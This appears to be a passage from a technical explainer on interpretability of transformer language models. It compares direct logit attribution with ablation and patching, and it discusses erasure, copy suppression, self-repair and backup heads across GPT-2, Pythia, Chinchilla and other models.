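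To remove the part of the state $h$ that lies along a unit vector $v$, a component has to read $v\cdot h$ and write $-(v\cdot h)\,v$. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in trained weights. Some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, and some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and write back roughly the negative of what they read. Weights alone don't show how often such components delete information, and Elhage and colleagues noted that these components might do so only under certain conditions.

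### One head in a four-layer model

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) traced a complete case of erasure in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers of eight heads each and a residual stream of 512 entries. They define erasure as a sequence in which a component writes a vector, later components use it, and an erasing component reads it and writes its negative.

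To follow a vector through the model, they use the projection ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}.$$

Here $b$ is the output of the component under study, and $a$ is either the residual stream at some later point or another component's output. If $a$ is the stream, a ratio of 1 means $b$ is fully present along its own direction, and 0 means none of it remains there. If $a$ is another component's output, a negative ratio means that component writes partly in the opposite direction to $b$. In the two-coordinate example, head H writes (3, 0) and the state becomes (3, 0.5), so the ratio is 1. The MLP then writes (−2.5, 1), which has a ratio of −0.83 to H's output. The final state, (0.5, 1.5), has a ratio of 0.17.

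Janiak and colleagues computed the ratio for every head and MLP on 300 samples of training text. The clearest case was L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0, counting both from zero). Its ratio stayed at about 1 from when the head wrote its output through the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2.

Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently counteracted L0H2's output, together removing a median of 90.7% of it. The middle half of the cases ranged from 70% to 113%, so the heads sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written. The blog post *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* attributes most of this variation to position in the text, not to differences between prompts.

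The six heads might supply a constant offset that happens to oppose L0H2, so a negative projection ratio alone does not establish erasure. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input that the layer 2 heads use to compute their values, which determine what the heads copy. The heads still attended to the same positions, and L0H2's output remained in the residual stream for all other components.

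With this change, the ratio after layer 2's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12. Janiak and colleagues conclude that about 85% of the removal in that layer depends on the heads reading L0H2. The ratio still fell in later layers, so other components apparently contribute to the erasure.

The experiment is strong evidence that the heads read the vector and write its negative. The middle step of the definition has less support, because Janiak and colleagues did not identify which components use L0H2's output before layer 2 removes it. The blog post says only that the head's function is not fully clear and that the head resembles others that carry positional information.

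### A correct sum with a misleading term

Suppose that a writer adds the vector $w$ and an eraser later adds $-\alpha w + r$, where $\alpha$ is the share it removes and $r$ is the rest of its output. Let $u$ be the direction that gives a chosen logit difference under the frozen scale, so that each component's DLA is its dot product with $u$. The two terms then sum to

$$u\cdot w + u\cdot(-\alpha w + r) = (1-\alpha)\,u\cdot w + u\cdot r.$$

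The right-hand side is exactly what the two components leave in the final state, so erasure can't make the sum of DLA terms wrong. But DLA groups the vectors by the component that wrote them, and this can give a poor account of either component. In the following example, $u\cdot w$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $u\cdot r$ is 0.3:

| Content | Written by the writer | Written by the eraser | Left at the output |
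|---|---|---|---|
| The writer's vector | +1.0 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| The eraser's other output | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| DLA (column total) | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |

Only a tenth of the writer's vector survives, and the eraser's other output accounts for most of the remaining support for the answer. DLA nevertheless assigns the writer the largest positive contribution and the eraser a negative one. The logit lens can also mislead between the two writes, where its readout includes the +1.0 but not the −0.9. A token can then rise in the early layers only because a vector has not yet been removed.

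To measure this effect in GELU-4L, Janiak and colleagues compared L0H2's DLA with that of the six erasing heads on 30 samples of training text. At every position, they used the logit difference between the model's top two predictions. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that disappears when the heads can't read L0H2's output.

The two sets of values had a correlation of −0.702, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.613. Perfect erasure would give −1 for both. On average, the erasing heads cancel about 61% of the logit difference that DLA attributes to L0H2. This figure can be lower than the 90.7% from the projection ratio because it excludes removal that doesn't depend on reading L0H2. It also measures cancellation along the directions that separate pairs of tokens, where the removal may be less complete than along L0H2's output as a whole.

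Some correlation is expected because a head's output is linear in its values once its attention pattern is fixed, so the sign and slope are more informative. According to the blog post, the correlation was only −0.159 when the comparison used the erasing heads' whole output, probably because these heads also do a lot of unrelated work. A researcher with only the ordinary DLA values would therefore have had little chance of noticing the cancellation.

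### Four prompts that make the head look useful

Janiak and colleagues then built cases in which L0H2 appears to help the model find the right word. They first looked for tokens whose unembedding rows consistently align with the head's output. For four of these tokens, they wrote a prompt that made the token the model's top prediction:

| End of the prompt | Top prediction | Second | Logit difference |
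|---|---|---|---|
| "either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
| A Python class, ending in "def" | __ (double underscore) | get | 3.02 |
| "the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

In each case, DLA attributes a substantial part of the lead to L0H2. This doesn't by itself show that the head detects "top" in the first prompt and promotes its opposite.

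The control replaced L0H2's input with unrelated text of the same length, using 300 random samples. L0H2 still appeared to favour "bottom" over "top" by about the same amount, although its input no longer mentioned a cupboard. The same replacement greatly changed the contribution of the head with the highest DLA on each prompt. L0H2 therefore can't be using the words of the prompt to choose the answer.

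The evidence for erasure comes from the projection ratios and from blocking what the layer 2 heads read. The control doesn't show erasure by itself, because a head that wrote a constant vector would give the same result even if no later layer removed anything. Together, the experiments show that the obvious reading of L0H2's term is wrong in two separate ways: the head does not respond to the prompt, and most of what it writes does not reach the output.

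### Does this happen in larger models?

Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, and they picked that head because it showed the effect most clearly. Their results show that erasure can make DLA misleading, but not how common this is.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the cosine between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to. They used ten grade-school maths problems and Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. The cosine was mostly positive in the early layers, largely negative for the rest of the first half of the network, and sharply positive from near the middle. They interpret negative values as erasing features and positive values as strengthening them. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 models with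 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The cosine changed from negative to positive between 56% and 75% of the depth in all but one of their 36 comparisons.

If this interpretation is right, DLA is least reliable for components in the first half of a model, because the layers that follow them do the most erasing. But the cosine compares a layer with the whole stream, so it can't show that one component removes another's output. A layer could produce a negative cosine just by shrinking a large vector common to all inputs. Csordás and colleagues also point out that models may store many features in overlapping directions, and that the measure misses new features a layer writes while erasing old ones.

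### Suppression in GPT-2

Erasure differs from suppression, in which a later component lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers have raised as a prediction. An erased vector may have served some internal purpose, and the tokens it favours through the unembedding are incidental. In suppression, the model was moving toward predicting the token, so the early readout is accurate and DLA correctly attributes some of that promotion to the earlier component. However, that component contributes less to the final lead than its DLA term suggests.

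The best-known examples are L10H7 and L11H10, two attention heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found them while searching for the heads that supply the name in sentences such as the one about Mary and John. These two heads instead reduce the correct name's lead, which grew when Wang and colleagues replaced what the heads send directly to the logits. They called them negative name mover heads and speculated that they help the model hedge, since confident mistakes greatly increase the training loss.

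*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains L10H7 more fully. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", a word that has already appeared. L10H7 attends back to that "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for the correct word, "war".

The weights fit this account. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. When a token's unembedding row is used as the head's query, which determines where the head attends, the best match is the same token for 95.7% of the vocabulary.

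They then kept only the part of the head's direct output that performs copy suppression, by lowering an attended token's logit along that token's own unembedding row. They kept this part only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens rated most likely to come next. This retained 76.9% of the head's effect, measured by how far the output distribution moved when they replaced the rest with its average. L10H7 affects the loss mostly through its direct contribution to the logits, so DLA suits this head well.

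The name task was nevertheless misleading about the head's role. The correct answer in that task is always a name that has already appeared, so a head that lowers the logits of repeated words will always seem to hurt performance. On ordinary text, the same behaviour lowers the model's average loss. Removing the head's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, though McDougall and colleagues don't claim that the head formed because of calibration.

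Copy suppression also gives the shared-basis assumption some support, because a head in layer 10 responds to the same directions that the logit lens uses. The match is only partial, since McDougall and colleagues recovered only 25% of the head's effect when they computed its attention to each token from that token's unembedding direction alone. The head also stops suppressing a word when the components that predicted that word are ablated, which is one source of self-repair.

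### Counting letters

Two studies from 2026 use the logit lens to argue that a model's last layers act against an answer. Both examine open models released in 2024.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to count letters, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3, equally often, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Linear probes at the end of the word still recovered the count more than 80% of the time in most layers. The paper, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, concludes that the last layers suppress a correct answer.

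The evidence for suppression is that, on about 100 prompts that each model got wrong, the gap in lens probability between the model's answer and the correct one widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer added about 4 percentage points to this gap. In the last layer, the attention heads added about 9 points and the MLP about 8.

This gap is a poor measure of suppression because it also widens when the wrong answer rises and the right one does not change. Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" to nearly everything, and Datta and colleagues report that its last layer raises the probability of that default answer by about 30%. Choosing prompts that the model gets wrong also guarantees that the wrong answer finishes ahead. If neither answer has noticeable probability in the early layers, the gap must widen somewhere, even without suppression.

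Datta and colleagues also ran activation patching, but they only took activations from prompts where the model favoured the right answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, patching one head in the last layer moved the result 10% to 15% in the wrong direction, so that head seems to work against the correct count. They did not remove the late components on prompts the model got wrong, so suppression in those failures is an interpretation of the readouts that no intervention has tested.

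### Instructions not to say a word

Rana (2026) provides stronger evidence in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a study of instructions such as "Do not use the word 'Paris'". Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers, with and without an instruction that banned the expected word. (The figures here come from a corrected version. In the first version, the lens applied the final normalization twice at the last layer, among other errors, and Rana reran every experiment.)

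Under the lens, the expected word had almost no probability until layer 22 of 28. When the model obeyed the instruction not to use that word, the word's probability peaked near layer 25 and then fell, but when the model disobeyed, the probability kept rising. Among questions where the word had at least an 80% chance without the ban, its final probability averaged 0.22 when the model obeyed and 0.86 when it disobeyed.

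The last layer's role is less clear from DLA. On the same questions, when the model obeyed, the layer's MLP contributed +9.7 to the banned word's logit and its attention contributed −1.2, so the layer raised the logit of a word that the model then avoided. This is compatible with suppression because only differences between logits affect the prediction. The difference between the logits of the banned word and the word the model gave would have been a better measure of suppression.

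Rana tested the fall on 250 of the questions by replacing the residual stream after one layer, at the position where the model produces its answer, with its value from the run without the ban. When the model had obeyed the ban, replacing it after layer 24 or 25 raised the banned word's probability by only 0.02 to 0.07. Replacing it after layer 26 raised the probability by 0.24, and after layer 27, the last, by 0.38.

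The last figure is true by construction, because replacing the final state reproduces the other run's output. The earlier figures are more informative. When the state after layer 25 was replaced, the new state contained no information about the ban, yet the remaining two layers lowered the word's probability almost as far as before. They must have obtained the instruction through attention to earlier positions in the text. This agrees with the lens, whose readout begins to fall at about the same depth.

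The intervention confirms that the last two layers produce most of the suppression in successful cases, but it does not identify which components are responsible. Replacing the attention output of a single layer changed the probability by at most 0.10, and Rana did not patch the MLP outputs. When the model disobeyed, the instruction had on average made the banned word more likely, and replacing the late state with the one from the run without the ban lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15.

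### Varying the answers and adding patching

Janiak and colleagues recommend that anyone using DLA test many prompts with different correct answers. If L0H2 always adds the same amount to "bottom" relative to "top", it will seem to help when "bottom" is correct and to hurt when "top" is. Its apparent contribution to the correct answer averages to zero over equal numbers of both kinds of prompt. Testing prompts where the correct answer isn't a repeated word would similarly have shown that L10H7 does more than oppose correct names.

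Averaging over prompts removes only contributions unrelated to the correct answer. Suppose an early head always wrote a vector favouring the correct answer, whether "top" or "bottom", and later heads erased it. The early head's DLA would be positive on every prompt, so averaging would not reveal the erasure.

The second precaution, activation patching, covers this case because it lets the later layers respond to the change. If the later heads erase whatever they read, they will also erase an output patched in from another prompt, so most of the early head's contribution through the direct path will disappear from the result. Any remaining change must then include the head's indirect effects, which DLA doesn't measure.

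## Direct contribution compared with the effect of removal

The effect of ablating or patching a component can differ from its direct logit attribution (DLA), because later layers can respond to the change. Causal inference has standard terms for the quantities involved.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

A causal model consists of variables and the functions that determine them. An intervention fixes one variable at a chosen value and lets the functions determine the rest. Researchers in most fields must infer the functions from data, but those studying a neural network know every function, so they can calculate an intervention's effect exactly for any given input.

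Let $c$ be a component's output in the ordinary run, $\tilde c$ its replacement, and $M(c)$ the outputs of all later components when this one writes $c$. For a logit or logit difference $Y$, the effects are

$$\text{total} = Y\big(c, M(c)\big) - Y\big(\tilde c, M(\tilde c)\big),$$

$$\text{direct} = Y\big(c, M(c)\big) - Y\big(\tilde c, M(c)\big),$$

$$\text{indirect} = Y\big(c, M(c)\big) - Y\big(c, M(\tilde c)\big).$$

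A positive effect means the component increases $Y$. To measure the indirect effect, we keep the component in place and set the outputs of later components to what they would have been without it.

With a frozen scale, $Y$ is the sum of the DLA terms $u\cdot c_i$, where $u$ is the direction that gives $Y$. Replacing a component's output $c$ with $\tilde c$ has a direct effect of $u\cdot c - u\cdot\tilde c$, because the other components' terms cancel. If $\tilde c$ is zero, the direct effect equals the component's DLA, $u\cdot c$. If $\tilde c$ comes from another prompt, the two differ by the replacement's own DLA, which is usually small. When the scale is free to change, DLA differs from the direct effect of setting the component to zero by the error that Baroni and colleagues measured.

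The indirect effect is the sum of the changes in the later components' DLA, so with a frozen scale the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect.

In the two-coordinate example, the MLP subtracts five sixths of the value in coordinate 1, so the −2.5 it writes there is caused by head H's output. Without H, the MLP writes (0, 1).

| Run | H writes | MLP writes | Final state | A minus B |
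|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (3, 0) | (−2.5, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | −1 |
| H removed, MLP held | (0, 0) | (−2.5, 1) | (−2.5, 1.5) | −4 |
| H removed, MLP free to respond | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) | −1.5 |
| H kept, MLP as if H were absent | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 1.5) | +1.5 |

Subtracting each later row from the first gives a direct effect of +3, a total effect of +0.5 and an indirect effect of −2.5. H does favour A, but its total effect is only a sixth of its DLA. The ablation can distinguish erasure from a constant offset, which the ordinary run could not, because with a constant offset, removing H would lower A minus B by the full 3.

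### The first large comparison

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two measures in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball). For each attention and MLP layer, they computed DLA for the model's top token, with centred logits and a frozen scale. They then replaced the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and measured how much the same logit changed.

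They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of information they may need. Instead, the direct effect was larger on most prompts and in most layers. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers, where they agree partly because few components remain that could respond to the removal.

To find the cause, McGrath and colleagues recomputed every layer's DLA after each ablation. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit now lowered it less. The "Hydra effect" is the increase in one attention layer's contribution after another is ablated.

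They summed these changes into a compensatory effect:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \sum_{k\ \text{later}} \big(u\cdot\tilde c_k - u\cdot c_k\big),$$

where $\tilde c_k$ is the output of component $k$ after the ablation. This is the indirect effect with its sign reversed, so a positive value means that later layers restored part of the loss.

Across all prompts, the compensation followed the direct effect most closely at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of its variance. This measures how predictable the compensation was. The share of the lost logit it restored is a separate quantity, which was about 70% in the middle layers. At that rate, an attention layer with a DLA of 1 would have a total effect of about 0.3.

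Attention contributed considerably more to the compensation after early ablations. At layer 23, where compensation was the most predictable in the study, almost all of it came from MLPs that had opposed the top token in the ordinary run and opposed it less after the ablation.

### Erasure and self-repair in two equations

Erasure and self-repair can produce the same gap between direct and total effects. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a component that copies an input $u$ (here a number, not the direction above), so that $x=u$, and an output

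$$y = x + f(x,u),$$

where $f$ is the contribution of a later component. Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged for either of these functions:

$$f(x,u) = -x \quad\text{(erasure)},$$

$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u\\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}\quad\text{(self-repair)}.$$

In both cases, the component's DLA is $u$ and its total effect is zero. Under erasure, $y$ is always 0 because the later component cancels everything the earlier one writes. Under self-repair, $y$ is always $u$ because the earlier component supplies it in the ordinary run and the later one supplies it only after the ablation.

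DLA is therefore misleading in the erasure case, and ablation is misleading in the self-repair case if the question is what produced the output in the ordinary run. The later component's DLA in that run distinguishes the two cases here, since it is $-u$ under erasure and 0 under self-repair. In a real model, this value only suggests which case applies, because a component can have a negative DLA without responding to the component under study.

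### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

A year earlier, Wang and colleagues had found this kind of takeover in the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. When they ablated all three name mover heads at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated path patching in the ablated model and selected the eight heads with the largest direct effects, which they called backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these heads closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, and two copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

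Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused the compensation. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, which encourages the network to work without them. Chinchilla 7B also compensates despite being trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, though it may have contributed in GPT-2. Fine-tuning can also strengthen the compensation. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one name mover grew as GPT-2 small was fine-tuned on the same task.

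Neither DLA nor single ablations can reliably identify backups in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, derivative and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component. Its DLA can also be zero. In GPT-2 small, the best score based only on the intact model ranked a known backup above another head 66.5% of the time. Scoring heads by how much their DLA changed after removing the name movers raised this to 97.1%. However, that test favours DLA, because the original study had identified the backups in nearly the same way.

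The study also found that ablating the name movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so single ablations understate redundancy.

### Self-repair of single heads

Removing whole layers is a large intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual heads on ordinary training text, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They defined self-repair as the head's lost direct effect minus the resulting drop in the final logit. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

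Many late heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair on average. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original effect. For one head in Pythia-410M with substantial direct effects, the change in the logit after ablation had no clear relation to the head's direct logit attribution.

Some of the repair comes from the final normalization. Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. They divided the repair from normalization by the head's direct effect, limited each ratio to between 0% and 100%, and found averages of about 30% in many layers. They treat this as a rough figure because it depends heavily on the limits and the choice of tokens.

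The paper also describes the figure as 30% of self-repair, which is different from 30% of the direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1 and later changes restore 0.6, including 0.3 from normalization. Normalization then restores 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the self-repair.

Reduced erasure is another source, though they give no overall percentage for it. When they ablated a head just before the last MLP in Pythia-160M, the neurons that restored the most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the last layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of a chosen head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

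The neurons that contribute most to the repair vary from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. About 40% of the last layer's neurons also changed by smaller amounts that partly cancelled out, so the largest positive changes alone can add up to more than 100% of the repair.

Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about what this means for finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head can lose much of its apparent effect and still stand out. Partial repair is mainly a problem for borderline cases, but it also makes the size of an ablation effect a poor measure of how much a head normally contributes.

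### Does ablation reveal the response or create it?

Later components may counteract a head's output in every run, or they may change their own output only when someone ablates the head. There is good evidence for both.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for constant opposition. They asked Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They varied these neurons' signal with a dose $\lambda$ instead of only removing it. A dose of +1 leaves the signal at its ordinary value, 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values for a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 sets it to the counterpart's value.

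They then measured how much each later neuron or other direction contributed to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = a + g\lambda.$$

The slope $g$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 directions, and negative for 52 of those 68. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at half doses fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A component that switched on only after a complete loss would not produce such a line. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present.

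The line alone does not establish constant opposition, which requires the ordinary contribution, $E(1)=a+g$, to be negative. A backup with $a=0.5$ and $g=-0.5$ follows the proposed law perfectly, but it contributes 0.5 at a dose of 0 and nothing at a dose of +1, so it is dormant in the ordinary run. The paper's featured neurons in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral have clearly negative ordinary contributions of −2.1, −5.7 and −1.5. Llama's featured neuron contributes only −0.10.

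This matters for the name task, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the law, all with negative slopes. The slopes show that these heads respond gradually to the lost signal, but not that all seven opposed it beforehand. Four of the original eight backup heads looked like weak name movers before any ablation, which doesn't fit well with the idea that backup heads always oppose the signal.

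According to Ahmad and colleagues, normalization accounts for at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This doesn't contradict the earlier 30%, because they swapped a signal for its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, and calculated their percentage with a different denominator.

Layers commonly oppose each other in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's outputs in five of seven open model families, and that the later layer adjusts to the strength of the earlier one.

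The ablation itself may create the response, because it combines one component's altered output with a context that would never have produced it. Even a replacement taken from a real prompt can create a combination of activations that no input yields, and training does not prepare the model to handle such combinations sensibly. Repair through normalization, for example, results from the change in a vector's length and requires no mechanism for repair.

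Rushing and Nanda also suggest that backup heads might exist for reasons other than compensating for failed heads. Several heads may be able to perform the same task, each responding to a signal that it has not yet been done. The earliest head performs the task and removes the signal, so the others stay inactive. To test this, Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the ordinary name movers receive, and the backups began to copy names. The backups also sometimes copy names on general text without any intervention. By this account, ablation activates an ability that the model already had but was not using on the original prompt.

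Patching can also change the problem the model has to solve. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts in which some worked examples contradict others. Some heads register the conflict and others help resolve it. Patching the heads that register the conflict with activations from consistent examples removes the conflict, so those heads appear important for resolving it. The paper uses DLA to locate the resolving heads because DLA measures each head's contribution given the evidence that head received.

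### Accounting for the whole gap

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the difference between DLA and ablation into parts. They removed heads that retrieve the correct name in the name task and kept the scale from the ordinary run for every attribution. The fall in the logit difference is then

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

Here $D$ is the removed heads' DLA, $R$ is the gain from copy suppression heads subtracting less from the correct name's logit, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the changed normalization.

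In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten highest-ranked heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from reduced suppression, 0.51 from other components and 0.14 from normalization. The suppression heads had been subtracting 0.41 logits in the ordinary run, so about a third of the repair came from a reduction in suppression that was already present.

They also compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they chose ablations that removed roughly 0.8 logits of DLA, then repeated them while holding selected backup heads and the suppression heads at their ordinary outputs.

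| Pythia model | DLA removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with selected responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, removing heads that DLA rated as helpful slightly increased the correct name's lead. In the largest, removing them reduced the lead by more than two thirds of the contribution DLA attributed to them. Blocking the selected responses brought the reduction close to the DLA value in several models, which is strong evidence that those responses caused much of the gap between the two measurements.

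The 2.8B result shows that the responses can hide additional damage. When the selected heads were held fixed, the loss was twice the removed DLA, so the ablated heads must also have supported other components. The selected heads had been compensating for that lost support as well.

The smaller models rely more on suppression. In the 410M model, the suppression heads subtracted about 25% of the final logit difference, compared with 5% in the 12B model. With the logit lens, the correct name's lead rises above its final value and then falls in the four smaller models, while in the two larger ones it is highest at the output. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues suggest that suppression develops to correct this excess lead. Suppression and the excess broadly changed together during training, but no one has manipulated one to test its effect on the other.

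The trend does not justify trusting DLA in every large model. Chinchilla 7B restored about 70% of the lost logit at its middle layers, whereas Pythia-6.9B restored about a third in this experiment. The Chinchilla study removed whole layers on factual prompts, while this experiment removed chosen heads on the name task, so model size is not the only factor.

### Comparisons in other models

In other studies from 2026, agreement between DLA and ablation ranges from close to almost none. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared the two for individual heads on its reasoning prompts and found a strong correlation. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) used DLA to choose which heads to adjust when instructions conflict. Steering worked about as well when heads were chosen with a gradient measure that includes effects through later layers, and much worse when they were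 chosen at random. This supports DLA as a way to select useful heads with little compute, but steering can succeed without an exact ranking, and a gradient only approximates the effect of removing a head.

*reward-lens* (2026) reports the opposite for ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers for qualities such as helpfulness. Attribution here projects each component's output onto the direction that produces the score, instead of an unembedding row. Across 64 attention and MLP components, the rank correlation between attribution size and patching effect size was +0.075 for safety and −0.282 for helpfulness. Late MLPs had the largest attributions but almost no patching effect, while early layers had the largest patching effects. Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, so the exact values mean little, but the difference between early and late layers fits the results from Chinchilla.

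Heads with very different roles can also contribute equally to the answer's logit. Gema and colleagues compared heads that draw their contribution from the relevant sentence in a long text with heads that draw it from elsewhere. Both groups contributed strongly to the correct answer's logit, but ablating the first sharply reduced answer quality, while ablating the second did about as little harm as ablating random heads. DLA measures how much a head writes toward a token, and in this case the source of that contribution predicted the damage better than its size did.

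Ablation can also make a head look unimportant even when later layers don't respond to it. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) gave vision-language models images that contradicted common knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed many answers, but in 85.5% of those examples, ablating any one of the heads alone did not change the answer. Simple addition can explain this. If 21 heads each contribute 0.5 logits to an answer that leads by 5, removing all of them changes the answer but removing any one does not. Measuring the logit difference, not just the final answer, avoids this problem.

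*Explaining the Explainer* (2026) found DLA less suitable than patching for finding complete circuits. In a transformer that infers equations from data, DLA selected larger circuits than patching methods did, and the paper notes that any cutoff for DLA scores is arbitrary. Some authors limit what they claim from attribution. For example, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by attribution without assuming that the scores add up to the effect of an intervention.

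DLA and ablation can also disagree because the ablation is implemented incorrectly. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a correct head ablation with a plausible one, taken from existing code, that intervened at the wrong point in the layer. The two sets of head effects had a correlation of 0.057 and shared none of their top five heads. A comparison with DLA therefore needs a check that the ablation removes the same vector that DLA measures.

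### Why a low DLA does not mean a component is unimportant

A component can have a large total effect even if it adds nothing directly to the answer's logit. In Chinchilla 7B, ablating early layers changed the output greatly, although their direct logit attribution was almost zero. A component at an earlier position in the text necessarily has zero direct effect, because its output can reach the final position only through an attention head.

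In the name task, four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small send the name movers a signal that reduces their attention to the repeated name. Wang and colleagues patched only the path from these four heads to the vectors that determine where the name movers attend. The name movers then attended more to the wrong name, and the correct name's lead fell significantly. DLA attributes the answer to the name movers, although they depend on the earlier heads to select it.

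A low DLA therefore supports only the claim that a component writes little toward the measured token in that run. A small ablation effect is also ambiguous because the component may be unused, or later components may have compensated for its removal.

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How much did this component write toward the answer in this run? | DLA with a frozen scale |
| What would the output be if this component were missing? | Total effect, with a stated replacement |
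| How much does the component matter through later components? | Indirect effect, or path patching for a particular route |
| Does a later component cancel this one in the ordinary run? | The later component's DLA, and its change when it can no longer read the earlier output |
| Which components can take over? | DLA or ablation effects measured again after the removal |
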